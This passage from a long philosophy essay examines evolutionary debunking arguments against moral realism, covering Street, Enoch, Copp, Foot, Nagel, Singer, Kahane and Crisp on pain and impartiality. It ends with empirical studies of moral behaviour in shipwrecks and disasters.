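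If the claim is false, we are wrong to think that we have more reason to eat food we like than food we dislike, that a root canal is better with an anaesthetic, and that we should give aspirin to people with headaches. Many or most of our value judgements would be false, whatever caused them. Street objects that a realist who sees no relation between selection and the truth must accept this conclusion. Skarsaune answers that, if the claim is false, the realist would be right to accept it.

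Skarsaune concedes that selection also gave us tendencies that have little to do with pleasure, but he thinks these are weaker. Of Street's examples, Christian ethics rejects returning good for good and ill for ill, Nietzsche rejected admiring altruists, and most people Skarsaune knows reject treating outsiders worse, whereas nobody manages to stop thinking it bad to starve. This is a reasonable point about hunger, but it is less convincing about partiality to one's own children, which is also strong and which few people reject. The farmer enjoys seeing her children drink, so on Skarsaune's account their drinking is good for her, but it doesn't follow that she may refuse the neighbours.

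Arguing from both cases at once is also odd. An astrologer could say that if the planets shape character as astrologers suppose, astrological beliefs are reliable, and if they don't, those beliefs are false however people formed them. Both statements may be right, but they give nobody a reason to believe in astrology. Skarsaune's argument reassures only someone who is already entitled to think that pain is bad. Most of us feel sure that we are, but the astrologer feels sure too, so the dispute is about whether a person may use a value judgement to defend value judgements.

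### Is the reply circular?

Street thinks this reply begs the question. In *Reply to Copp* (2008), she argues that a realist cannot answer her by assuming that many of our values are true and then pointing out that evolution gave us those values. This restates the coincidence between evolved values and true ones without explaining it. Elsewhere she compares the realist to someone who insists, with no evidence, that he has won the New York Lottery. In *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism*, Horn similarly objects that the influence of evolution has already defeated the premises the reply needs.

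Korman and Locke think the charge of begging the question is misguided, and they consider three things it could mean. The first is that nobody may use as evidence a claim that an opponent disputes. But then a single sceptic, or "an unruly philosophy major", could make all of our beliefs unjustified by disputing them. The second is that nobody may trust a source without independent evidence that it is reliable. But that evidence would come from another source, which would need independent evidence too, and so on without end. This is why we are entitled to trust memory and perception until something counts against them. The third is that nobody may reason from a set of beliefs to the reliability of those same beliefs. Banning this altogether would also lead to general scepticism.

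Their own objection is that a realist who admits that no moral fact helps to explain his moral beliefs has given up the right to trust them. They describe Jack, a man who believes that protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. He believes it because some Martians told him so. Jack then learns that the Martians had done no physics and just liked the sound of the word "proton", and that a law of Martian psychology guaranteed that they would like it. He might reason that protons do cause the streaks, that the laws of nature make this reliably true, and that the Martians could not easily have told him anything else, so he could not easily have been wrong. This reasoning is coherent, but it would plainly be silly to keep the belief on these grounds.

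Adding a third factor does not help Jack. Suppose he learns in some ordinary way that a proton has just passed through the chamber, and he concludes without looking that there is a streak. The proton explains both the streak and his belief in it. He still ought to withhold judgement, because he has only the Martians' word for the connection between protons and streaks. Korman and Locke argue that Enoch similarly has only his evolved convictions to support the connection between survival and goodness.

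This seems to me the best objection to Enoch, though Korman and Locke admit they have yet to work out the principle behind it. They propose, roughly, that we should give up a belief about some subject if we think no facts about that subject help to explain the belief. Which beliefs we should give up then depends on how we divide up subjects. If the future is a subject of its own, we should also give up our belief that the sun will set in the west tomorrow, because no fact about the future explains it.

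Berker (2014) suspects that Street's challenge depends little on evolutionary history. He argues that the challenge, pressed far enough, becomes the general problem of justifying our basic faculties without begging the question, which arises for everybody. He is right that we can test our eyesight only by looking at things. But we also believe that the things we look at affect our eyes, whereas Enoch denies that goodness affects anything.

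### What the organic account adds

Enoch assumes that survival is good, and defenders of the organic account claim to show why it is. They argue that a mouse exists only by working to stay in existence, so whatever helps it continue is good for it. Biologists can describe this work without consulting anyone's moral intuitions. If the argument succeeds, the realist can defend the premise that survival is good without relying on our conviction that survival counts in favour of an action, which selection would have given us whether or not it was true.

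This reply might also meet Korman and Locke's objection, which does not apply to views that identify moral facts with the natural facts that explain our moral beliefs. Facts about what keeps people alive help to explain why people value water and fear wolves. If being good for an organism consists in helping it stay viable, then goodness was among the causes of those beliefs. Enoch could not accept this, because he denies that truths about value are natural facts, but a realist who reads the organic account as a theory of natural value could.

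However, as the case of the salmon showed, biology alone cannot establish what a creature's good consists in. So the organic account replaces Enoch's assumption with the assumption that what an organism works to maintain is good for it. This is probably easier to accept, since it requires only that survival be good *for* the creature that survives.

For that reason it also supports less. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis maintain themselves as a mouse does, so on the organic account antibiotics are bad for them. Doctors do not treat this as even a slight reason to withhold the drug. Enoch can say that he meant the survival of creatures like us, but on the organic account the same kind of value is present in every living cell, so the account gives him no basis for that restriction.

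It is hard to show that what is good for one creature gives another a reason to act, and this is a problem between people too. Jonas faced it when he tried to derive duties from the value of life. Even the belief that it is good to feed one's children relies on this inference, since the child's survival is good for the child, but the reason is supposed to be the parent's. Selection explains why parents feel they have such a reason, but that doesn't show that they have one.

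A realist who ignores the step may end up defending too much. Hostility to strangers probably kept some of our ancestors alive, so by Enoch's reasoning it was good in some way. He would answer that the strangers' survival was good too, and that the hostility may have destroyed more than it protected. This answer is right, but it requires survival to be good no matter whose it is, and the organic account shows at most that each organism's survival is good for that organism.

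### Copp on what societies need

David Copp's moral theory makes morality depend on the needs of a society rather than those of an individual organism. Copp (2012), in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, describes moral naturalism as the view that moral facts are natural facts and that their normativity, or bearing on what people ought to do, is also natural. On his society-centred theory, an act is wrong, roughly, if it breaks the moral code whose general acceptance would best enable the society to meet its needs. A society needs its population to continue, its members to cooperate and its neighbours to leave it in peace. Gampel, reviewing *Morality in a Natural World* (2007), a collection of Copp's essays, calls the book an ambitious defence of naturalistic moral realism.

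In a drought, a code that required people with wells to share would probably serve a village better than one that let them refuse. If so, Copp's view implies that a farmer with a well ought to share, whatever she thinks about it. Copp does not have to derive her duty from her own need for water or her neighbour's.

David Copp answered Street in *Darwinian Skepticism about Moral Realism* (2008) with what he called a quasi-tracking account. It is compatible with the adaptive link account, on which selection favoured value judgements for their useful effects. On Copp's account, selection favoured people inclined to cooperate because cooperation helped them to have more children. Societies also need cooperation, and Copp holds that moral truth depends on what societies need, so the inclination pushed people's beliefs roughly towards the truth. *Darwinism and Moral Realism*, a study of the exchange,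 says that on this account our moral beliefs "semi-track" the moral truth.

"Roughly" allows for some large errors. Selection also favours cheating when nobody is likely to notice, and cooperating only with people who can return the favour, who may be only part of a society. A more troubling case for Copp is a village that meets its needs very well by denying three unpopular families access to its water. He has to argue that the village would do better still if it treated them fairly. That is often true, but a slave could reasonably object that whether his master wrongs him should not depend on whether treating him fairly would benefit their society.

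Street replies that Copp faces the circularity problem again, because he has to say how he knows that moral truth depends on the needs of societies. Her more distinctive point is to separate realism about morality from realism about normativity, which concerns what people have reason to do. Copp recognises both moral reasons and reasons of self-interest, but denies any further standpoint from which one kind overrides the other. So the farmer may learn that morality requires her to share and that self-interest favours refusing, but on Copp's view there is no further fact about what she has most reason to do.

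Street concludes that Copp is not the kind of realist her dilemma targets. The facts about what a country's customs law requires don't depend on a smuggler's attitudes, but he can know them all and still ask why he should comply. Street can accept moral facts of this kind. The consistent Caligula could agree that he is violating the code that would best serve Rome and carry on without being mistaken about his reasons. So Copp may well be right that evolution gave us roughly accurate beliefs about what morality requires, but his account leaves open whether a person has most reason to do what it requires.

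### The life of the species

Philippa Foot looked to biology for a standard that is broader than one organism's survival but isn't set by a society's needs. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that we judge a living thing by how members of its species live. Owls hunt at night, so an owl that can't see in the dark is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats the kill without joining the hunt is defective too, although it may be healthier than the others. Human beings depend on promises, mutual help and the care of children, so on Foot's view a person who cannot keep a promise has a defect of the same general kind as the wolf's.

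By this standard, a bee that dies defending the hive is doing what such bees do, and the farmer who gives her children the last of the water need not be malfunctioning. The judgement that she should not let a neighbour die of thirst would also be about what human life requires, so it would not need a separate step from his good to hers.

Micah Lott uses this view against Street in *Must Realists Be Skeptics?* (2018). If moral truths are about what it is to live well as a human being, they depend on what human beings are like. The same evolutionary process that made human beings what they are also gave them their basic evaluative tendencies. Lott thinks this is a principled, non-question-begging reason to expect those tendencies to push people towards the truth. His is one of the replies to which Korman and Locke's objection does not apply.

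But evolution also made humans quick to distrust outsiders, and that is as typical of us as keeping promises. Foot and Lott need a way to say which typical features set the standard. Biologists usually identify a trait's function by asking what selection favoured it for. A bull elephant seal weighs several times as much as a cow because the biggest bulls win the fights and father most of the pups. Most bulls never mate, and fighting bulls sometimes crush pups in their way, so the bulls' size has a function but doesn't benefit most of the seals. William FitzPatrick argued in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that natural functions serve the replication of genes, and serve the organism's welfare only so far as that helps. On this view, appealing to what is typical of a species doesn't remove the difference between survival and fitness.

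Foot tried to avoid this by separating function from adaptation. She said that an adaptation has a place in the history of a species, while a function has a place in the lives its members lead now. She therefore did not have to treat gene replication as the purpose of human life, and could say that a woman who chose friends over children had lived well. But she then needs another way to tell a good human life from a merely typical one, and the obvious way is to ask which lives seem good to us. Lott's claim to beg no questions looks weaker here, because evolution shaped our sense of a good human life.

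### Nagel's reversal

Thomas Nagel agrees with Street that if natural selection fully explains how we came to have our values, then realism about value is false. Street accepts that explanation and so rejects realism. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel keeps realism because he is more certain that pain is really bad, and not just something we hate, than he is of any complete Darwinian account of the mind. He concludes that the Darwinian account must be incomplete.

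Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on which starting point deserves more confidence. Nagel does not deny common descent or natural selection. The evidence for both is overwhelming, but it does not by itself show that selection fully explains our capacity to judge what is good, so it is a mistake to dismiss him as rejecting biology. But he infers a gap in the science from a conviction about value, and Street offers an explanation of why people would have that conviction even if it were false.

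To fill the gap, Nagel suggests that the laws of nature might include a tendency to produce life and beings who can recognise what is good. He has no designer in mind. On this suggestion, living things exist partly because without them there could be no value. Jonas also thought that value entered the world with life, but Nagel uses value to explain why there is life at all.

One criticism is that realism about value doesn't require history to have any such purpose. If pain is bad, it is bad whether the universe was always tending towards creatures that suffer or produced them by luck. Seven was prime before anyone could count, and hardly anyone infers that the universe produced mathematicians so that someone would know this. Nagel would reply that realists also have to explain how we came to know about value, and that a fluke would be an unacceptable explanation. A realist could answer with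 Skarsaune that, if pain is bad, ordinary selection was enough to produce creatures who suffer and mostly judge their suffering correctly. In his review of the book, Elliott Sober questioned the broader assumption that remarkable events must have been likely.

I also doubt that a cosmic purpose would help. Even if we learned that the universe tends to produce beings with strong convictions about value, we would still need to know whether those convictions tend to be true, and people who live for glory would be as sure as we are that theirs are. Nagel could tell whose convictions are true only by relying on his own judgement that pain is bad and glory is not worth an early death. If he may trust that judgement, he can be a realist without the cosmic purpose; otherwise, he loses his reason for believing in the purpose.

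## Pain and impartial concern

Nagel trusts his judgement that pain is bad but rejects the judgement that glory is worth an early death. Most people sort their convictions in a similar way, and several moral philosophers have proposed doing so by asking where each conviction came from. They argue that survival pressures discredit some of our values but not others. This approach, called selective debunking, offers the best support for the idea that a judge without those pressures would be less biased. Suppose natural selection explains why a parent puts her own children first, but not why she believes that a neighbour's child matters just as much. Someone who had never faced the same pressures could then share her belief about the neighbour's child without the suspect preference for their own.

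### Sorting convictions by their origin

Out-group bias looks like an ideal example of a value distorted by survival pressures. Street suggests that the tendency to treat out-group members worse spread because people who had it gave most of their help to relatives and to those likely to help them in return. People who already dislike the bias will probably feel that this explanation confirms the case against it.

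But almost the same explanation covers parental love, and hardly anyone who learns about kin selection decides to stop favouring his own children. So the evolutionary origin of the two tendencies cannot explain why people reject one and keep the other. People who turned against out-group bias probably did so for other reasons, for example because they met outsiders and found no difference that could justify treating them badly. A realist might say that, at least in this case, people corrected an evolved tendency by seeing the truth. Street answers that they relied on other values they held, which is compatible with the adaptive link account.

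Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), and Joshua Greene, in a 2008 essay, use evolutionary history to discredit the reluctance to push one person onto a trolley track to save five. Greene also cites brain scans in which dilemmas about hands-on harm produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than dilemmas about throwing a switch. He notes that people would ruin good clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, yet feel no such urgency about a distant child whom a donation could save. He thinks this is because our ancestors could help people nearby but not people on another continent. Singer thinks the belief that five deaths are worse than one has no comparable explanation, and regards it as closer to an insight of reason.

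Scarfone reads Singer and Greene as debunking the whole capacity behind our judgements about duties and prohibitions, which they say does not track moral truth. They exempt the capacity that produces utilitarian judgements, which favour whatever brings about the most well-being overall. Scarfone is convinced by an objection from Selim Berker. The debunker argues that the first capacity is unreliable because it responds to things that make no moral difference, such as how close the killer is to the victim. But the claim that closeness makes no difference is itself a moral intuition, and no brain scan could establish it. The debunker still has to argue about ethics in the ordinary way with people who think it worse to use a man's body as a brake than to divert a trolley towards him.

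### Sidgwick's principle

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) make the most ambitious version of the argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They defend the principle of universal benevolence, which they take from the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900). Sidgwick held that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than anyone else's. If the farmer's child and the neighbour's child are equally thirsty, they have equal claims on the water.

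Sidgwick thought it was as reasonable for a person to pursue only her own good (rational egoism) as to pursue everyone's good equally (universal benevolence). He could not decide between the two where they conflict, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think an evolutionary argument resolves it in favour of impartiality. They argue that selection would have favoured creatures that put themselves and their relatives first, so the appeal of egoism and partiality is suspect. Selection would not have favoured a creature that gave strangers' children as much food as its own, so they conclude that the appeal of universal benevolence must have some other source.

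De Lazari-Radek and Singer think this source is reason. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, but it may also let us grasp truths that don't help us survive, as it does in mathematics. Sidgwick had already answered Darwin's suggestion that people reared like hive bees would approve of killing their relatives. He thought it might cast doubt on particular common-sense rules, but not on a principle as abstract as impartial concern. If that principle is a necessary truth, rational beings should tend to converge on it, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer find something like it in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism.

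Critics doubt that evolution debunks egoism. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, accepts that selection probably explains the belief that we have a reason to seek our own good. But that belief also follows from universal benevolence, since everyone's good includes our own. Selection probably also explains the belief that we may give priority to ourselves and our families. Egoism is the stranger view that we have no reason to care about anyone else, and a thorough egoist would have fared badly in the small, close-knit groups in which our ancestors lived. Kahane thinks selection is more likely to explain why most people reject egoism. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, also argues against the debunking of egoism and of parts of common-sense morality.

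The other half of the argument, that selection cannot explain universal benevolence, is just as open to doubt. Kahane warns against "comforting just not so stories", confident claims that evolution could never explain a particular view. He also notes that utilitarianism, though it departs from common sense, builds on sentiments that selection probably favoured. Sympathy for companions is a likely example, since people can extend it by analogy to strangers. Culture may have widened it further. A state or religion that contains many peoples benefits from rules that ignore kinship, and someone who professes equal concern for all looks like a trustworthy partner. Nobody has shown that these explanations are correct, but if one of them is, universal benevolence has the same kind of origin as the convictions it was supposed to replace.

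A defender can reply that the principle goes well beyond what a state or religion needs, since it covers people we will never meet or trade with. This is some evidence that reasoning was involved, but it doesn't show whether reasoning discovered the principle or merely extended an evolved sympathy to everyone.

### Crisp's second thoughts

Crisp introduced an online discussion of the 2012 paper when it appeared. In the most recent contribution, an article also titled *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) still thinks that egoism resists debunking at least as well as impartiality does. Selection favours concern for oneself and one's kin, which is neither pure egoism nor pure impartiality. If someone objects that a bias towards oneself is useful, the egoist can answer that arithmetic is useful too, and that nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 because of its usefulness.

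The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks. Counting wolves helped our ancestors only if they counted correctly, whereas a bias towards oneself would be useful whether or not egoism is true. But the same difficulty affects de Lazari-Radek and Singer's comparison between moral insight and mathematics, so the difficulty does not favour their view.

Crisp also questions the evidence of agreement. The religious traditions mostly attach benevolence to roles and mutual help, which is far from Sidgwick's impersonal principle, and an egoist could cite the same traditions to support the view that some self-love is reasonable. Sidgwick denied that parents self-evidently have stronger duties to their own children than to others whose happiness they could affect equally. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that a strong feeling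 of rightness is not enough to justify partiality. Crisp accepts this, but adds that such a feeling isn't enough to justify universal benevolence either.

Even so, he has moved closer to their conclusion. He now finds it undeniable that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness. He imagines two acts that are alike in every respect, including any injustice they involve, except that one produces more happiness, and thinks nobody reasonable would choose the other. He then compares two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better. He is less sure that he has a reason to prefer his own benefit, because that preference gives weight to who he is, which seems to him a less secure basis for a rational judgement than the amount of value at stake. He thinks that if we visited one planet whose inhabitants threw away value for no reason and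 another whose inhabitants were entirely unselfish, we would have more cause to doubt the rationality of the wasteful ones.

These tests make a decent case against egoism but give little support to full impartiality. The farmer can agree that more happiness is better when all else is equal, and still think that all else isn't equal when one of the children is hers. Crisp himself says that his principle allows the value of partiality to outweigh it in some cases. He also doubts egoism because he has become more sympathetic to a Buddhist view on which there are only moments of consciousness and no lasting self, which makes it hard to say whose good the egoist is pursuing. If a life is instead a series of connected experiences, an egoist can still want that series to go well. None of these arguments depends on natural selection. Crisp ends by recommending that philosophers who disagree with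 equally competent colleagues suspend judgement, so he doesn't offer even these conclusions with much confidence.

### Whether anything is left to be impartial about

In his main objection, Kahane grants everything that de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about evolution and impartiality. Sidgwick's principle requires equal concern for each individual's good but does not specify what that good is. For that we rely on beliefs such as that pain is bad and pleasure is good, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit partiality, it should also discredit the belief that thirst is bad for the neighbour's child. The farmer could then divide the water equally but would have no reason to think that it does anybody good.

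If the selective debunker says that an evolutionary explanation defeats a belief, she must give up the belief that suffering is bad along with the belief in partiality. If she defends the belief that suffering is bad despite its evolutionary origin, she has to explain why a believer in partiality can't use the same defence.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer saw part of this problem and replied that if evolution could explain every theory of well-being, none would have an advantage, and we could go on choosing among them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is so great, and then learn that they all believe in his greatness because somebody brainwashed them. They should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than go back to their disagreement.

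Kahane also observes that some theories of well-being may be harder to debunk than others. This doesn't help the utilitarian, because beliefs about the value of pain and pleasure are among the easiest to debunk. It is less clear how selection would have produced the belief that understanding distant galaxies makes a life better. Someone who kept only the beliefs with the least obvious evolutionary explanation might care impartially about everyone's knowledge of astronomy while doubting that burns are bad for them.

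A utilitarian could instead be a realist about impartiality and an antirealist about well-being. Each person's good would then depend on their own attitudes, however evolution may have shaped them, but the duty to count everyone's good equally would not depend on anyone's attitudes. This position is consistent and meets the objection. It also implies that the ideally coherent Caligula's enjoyment of torture is good for him and counts as much as any other enjoyment, although his victims' suffering will nearly always outweigh it.

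### The Pain Dilemma

Most utilitarians would rather say that pain is simply bad, and realists often appeal to pain because it is hard to believe that agony would be fine if people approved of it. Street answers the realists with a second argument, the Pain Dilemma. She considers only the claim that a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it, which other reasons may outweigh, as when someone goes to the dentist. Street argues that if realism fails here, it also fails for the more ambitious claim that one person's pain gives other people a reason to act.

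Street suggests that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it takes it, without reflecting, as a reason to do whatever would end or reduce it. She compares the word "pain" to the phrase "Juliet's beloved". The phrase refers only to Romeo, but he is Juliet's beloved only because she loves him. In the same way, "pain" refers to the sensation, but the sensation is a pain only because of the creature's reaction to it. The two normally feel like a single experience, but the sensation can occur without the reaction. After certain drugs or operations, some patients who had been in terrible pain reported that they still had the same sensation but it no longer bothered them. By Street's definition, these patients were no longer in pain.

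The dilemma depends on whether the realist agrees that pain requires a reaction of this kind.

1. Suppose the realist denies it. Then it must be possible to be in pain and like it.
2. Imagine a patient with a broken leg. One drug stops him minding the sensation in it, and another makes him enjoy it, as people enjoy a massage. The realist has to say that the sensation still gives him a reason to get rid of it. Street thinks the patient could correctly reason that healing would cost him a small pleasure, and that he should let the leg heal anyway because he needs to walk.
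3. If the realist insists that the sensation is bad, Street asks why nearly everybody dislikes the feeling of cuts, burns and broken bones. Creatures that relished it would have left very few descendants. The realist then faces the Darwinian dilemma again.
4. Suppose instead that the realist agrees that pain requires the reaction. Then a pain is bad partly because the creature that has it reacts against it, so its badness depends on an evaluative attitude and is not the kind of truth that realism, as Street defines it, requires.

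The patient with the broken leg seems to be a good counterexample to the view that a sensation can be bad in itself however much someone likes it. So the realist should agree that pain involves some reaction, and Street's argument then depends on whether agreeing means giving up realism.

Skarsaune argues that Street conflates four states of mind: disliking a sensation, feeling pushed to stop it, believing that there is a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. An animal with no concepts can be in pain, so pain does not require beliefs about reasons or badness. It may well require dislike, but Skarsaune argues that realists never denied that pain's badness depends on dislike. Derek Parfit held that sensations are painful partly because we dislike them while we have them. Thomas Nagel thinks a sufferer unreflectively wants to be rid of the pain, and he uses the badness of pain as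 a leading example of an objective value. If Street's definition of realism excludes Parfit and Nagel, hardly any realists are left for her argument to refute.

Skarsaune proposes defining realism about value as the view that evaluative facts are independent of our *beliefs and judgements*. On this view, someone in agony who judges that his agony isn't bad is mistaken.

Parfit invented a case that shows this disagreement is about more than wording. A man cares about his pain as everyone does, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. On Monday he willingly chooses agony the next day over a mild ache on Wednesday, and he screams when Tuesday comes. A realist would say that Tuesday's agony gives him a reason on Monday to choose differently. Street has argued that he has no such reason if his indifference really fits with everything else he values.

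Nearly everyone agrees that pain is bad. Skarsaune notes that ascetics who seem to welcome pain usually do so because they think it improves the soul, not because they doubt that it is bad in itself. We would expect this agreement if pain's badness were an independent fact, but also if selection had made everyone hate pain, so it does little to show which is true. Skarsaune therefore answers the Pain Dilemma without removing the original Darwinian worry, since he still has to explain how we know that the sensations we dislike are bad and not merely disliked.

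### Knowing pain by having it

Some realists reply that we know directly that pain is bad, because the badness is part of what the sufferer feels. On this view, nobody infers that a migraine is bad from a theory, or from a sense of conviction that might have any number of causes. Neil Sinhababu compares noticing the badness to noticing that an experience of lemon yellow is bright. If this is right, the badness itself helps to cause the belief that pain is bad, unlike the belief that Jack got from the Martians in Korman and Locke's example.

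The reply would also answer Kahane, because a believer in partiality can't use it. A mother may feel certain that her daughter matters more than other children, but the daughter's importance is not a feature of the mother's experience in the way the unpleasantness of her migraine is. But a utilitarian who says only that the badness of pain is obvious on careful reflection gives the mother the same defence, since special duties to one's children also seem obvious to most people who reflect carefully.

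Street can object that sufferers are aware only of their own reaction to the sensation. The patients who stopped minding their pain still felt the same sensation but apparently noticed nothing bad in it, so whatever badness they had been aware of disappeared with their dislike. A creature that had evolved to hate injuries would feel what we feel and be just as convinced that its pain was bad, whether or not independent truths about value exist.

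The realist can accept that the unpleasantness disappears with the dislike and say that it was there, and was bad, while the dislike lasted. She has a harder time defending the claim that feeling an urgent wish for something to stop is the same as knowing that one has a reason to stop it. Someone in severe pain will find it very difficult to take the difference between the two seriously, but Street and the realist disagree about that difference, and introspection may be unable to reveal it. Direct awareness of pain seems a better defence than anything available for partiality, but it is not a proof.

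Sinclair offers a more modest defence in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose I judge that Jones acts wrongly in torturing someone, partly because evolution gave me a capacity for moral judgement and partly because I can see that he is causing unwanted agony. This explains my judgement without assuming that it is true. But if the agony is what makes the torture wrong, then without it the act would not have been wrong and I would not have condemned it. My judgement therefore varies with the moral truth even though evolution helps to explain it. Sinclair admits he is assuming that the torture is wrong and that the agony makes it so. He considers this fair because the debunker claimed that evolutionary explanations *show* our judgements to be insensitive to moral truth, and one possible case is enough to refute that. It does refute the claim, but it gives nobody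 a positive reason to think that their own judgements are sensitive to moral truth.

Knowing that my pain is bad for me also doesn't establish that you have a reason to help. Skarsaune distinguishes the claim that pain is bad for the person who feels it from the claim that it is bad without qualification, and direct awareness supports at most the first. Sidgwick's principle could supply that reason, since it gives my good and yours equal importance. Awareness of pain would then provide the content that Kahane found missing from the principle, and the principle would extend to other people what each of us knows only about our own pain. But if selection or culture explains the appeal of the principle, each person knows only that their own pain is bad for them.

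### Pain and the organic account

Pain supports the organic account in one respect, since it protects the body. Children born without a sense of pain bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones, and many die young. An organism that feels pain can detect some dangers before they kill it, which is close to what Di Paolo means by adaptivity.

But the badness of pain does not track the threat to survival. A kidney stone can be agonising without threatening a person's life, and an early cancer can be fatal without hurting. If the badness of pain consisted in the danger it signals, the kidney stone would hardly matter, and relieving the agony without reducing the danger would do the patient no good. Similarly, when patients stopped minding their pain, something bad had gone, although their injuries remained and presumably so did the threat to their bodies. Street can explain this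 by the change in their attitude, but Weber and Varela, who derive every value from the organism's wish to continue, have no obvious explanation.

The organic account does better when it treats feeling as the basic value. On that version, the kidney stone is bad because it hurts, and the need to survive explains only why creatures came to feel pain and what hurts them. As in Skarsaune's argument, selection could then have given us different pains without making us wrong about any of them. This weakens the case that survival pressures distorted this value, but it also weakens the link between value and precariousness. A being that could suffer but not die would still have something bad in its life. And if a bacterium feels nothing, the organism that defenders of the account have relied on most lacks the value that human beings are surest of.

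### Which values survive

Which values a selective debunker can keep depends on whether she is a realist and on what she thinks can outweigh a suspect origin. In the table, a value "falls" if people lose their justification for it, but nothing here shows that any value is false.

| Assumption | Out-group bias | Priority for one's own children | Equal concern for everyone | Badness of one's own pain |
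|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, and an evolutionary explanation always defeats a value | Falls | Falls | Stands if neither selection nor culture explains it, but has no content | Falls |
| Realism, and each of us knows directly that pain is bad | Falls | Falls | Stands on the same condition, and applies to pain | Stands |
| Realism, and careful reflection can outweigh a suspect origin | Probably falls | Probably stands, within limits | Probably stands alongside it | Stands |
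| Constructivism | Falls for anyone whose other values conflict with it | Stands for most people | Stands for anyone whose other values lead to it | Stands for nearly everyone |

The hope that a judge free of survival pressures would be less biased depends on the view in the second row. Only on that view do evolutionary origins discredit the farmer's preference for her own children and still leave something to be impartial about. The view requires realism, a special kind of knowledge about pain, and an impartial principle that neither selection nor culture can explain, and each of these is open to serious doubt.

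Even then, fewer values remain than most utilitarians would want. Direct awareness can presumably tell us about pleasure as well as pain, but nobody is directly aware of the badness of being dead. If the farmer died painlessly in her sleep, a judge who kept only the values in the second row could count the pleasures she would have had and her children's grief, but not her wish to go on living, because selection explains the value we place on staying alive at least as well as it explains our partiality to our children.

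## What danger, hunger and disgust do to moral judgement

If natural selection explains the farmer's partiality to her own children, she has it in wet years as well as in droughts. But people who say that survival pressures distort our values may instead mean that thirst or fear makes a person judge or behave worse than she otherwise would. This separate claim is easier to test, because researchers can't rerun human evolution with different pressures, but they can compare people who are in danger, hungry or disgusted with people who are not.

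A threat can also change what someone does without changing what he thinks is right. A man who pushes past a child to reach a lifeboat may know that he shouldn't. The danger has affected his moral judgement only if he comes to believe that he is entitled to the seat.

### Who survives a shipwreck

Shipwrecks are a rough test of whether people follow a moral rule when doing so may kill them, because "women and children first" tells men to give up lifeboat places they may need. Frey, Savage and Torgler (2010), in *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms*, compared the *Titanic*, which hit an iceberg in 1912, with the *Lusitania*, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915. The ships carried 2,207 and 1,949 people, and about two thirds of those on each ship died. But the *Titanic* sank in 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the *Lusitania* in 18 minutes.

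The researchers compared the survival of various groups with that of third-class passengers aged 35 or over who were travelling without children. Kluger, in *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, reports these differences:

| Group | *Titanic* | *Lusitania* |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 | nearly 31% better | 0.7% worse |
| Men aged 16 to 35 | 6.5% worse | 7.9% better |
| Women aged 16 to 35 | 48.3% better | 10.4% better |
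| First-class passengers | 43.9% better | 11.5% worse |

Frey and colleagues think that time explains the contrast. Danger sets off a surge of adrenaline that lasts a few minutes, and on the *Lusitania* the impulse to flee prevailed until the end. On the *Titanic* that impulse had time to wear off, and people went back to following social norms. But the sinkings differed in other ways too. The *Lusitania*'s passengers were sailing in wartime and knew what had happened to the *Titanic*. According to Live Science's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, both captains ordered women and children first, but the *Lusitania* tipped so far to one side that half her lifeboats were hard to board and the other half hard to launch. Young men may have survived because they were good at climbing and swimming, not because they had stopped caring about others.

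Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, studied 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, with over 15,000 people on board. In the 16 wrecks other than the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*, 17.9 per cent of the women and 34.6 per cent of the men survived. Women had a clear advantage on only two ships, the *Titanic* and the *Birkenhead*, and a clear disadvantage on 11. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers. Women did no worse, relative to men, on ships that sank quickly than on ships that sank slowly, which counts against Frey and colleagues' explanation. When the American steamer *Arctic* sank slowly in 1854, her captain ordered women and children first, but every woman and child on board died.

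Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in such disasters. They recognise that men would probably survive more often anyway, because they are stronger and move faster through crowded, tilting corridors, but reason that a gap this large still shows that men seldom let others go first. That seems fair, though less dramatic help could have gone undetected, since nobody knows how wide the gap would have been if no man had helped.

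The captain's order seems to matter. In the most reliable of the tests, it improved women's chances relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points, although only five captains in the full sample gave it. On the *Titanic*, officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. Elinder and Erixson therefore attribute the priority women received to the captain's policy rather than the men's moral sentiments. If they are right, the *Titanic* is poor evidence that conscience returns as adrenaline fades. Survival records reflect what people did, sometimes at gunpoint, and reveal very little about what they thought they ought to do.

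### When danger makes people more helpful

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the American military paid university teams to study how civilians respond to extreme stress. According to *Altruism and its relationship to resilience during disaster*, officials assumed that people would panic and become aggressive. Much of the later evidence contradicts this assumption. *Theorizing disaster communitas* describes the writer Rebecca Solnit's work on disasters such as the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and the Mexico City earthquake of 1985, after which people rescued, fed and sheltered strangers.

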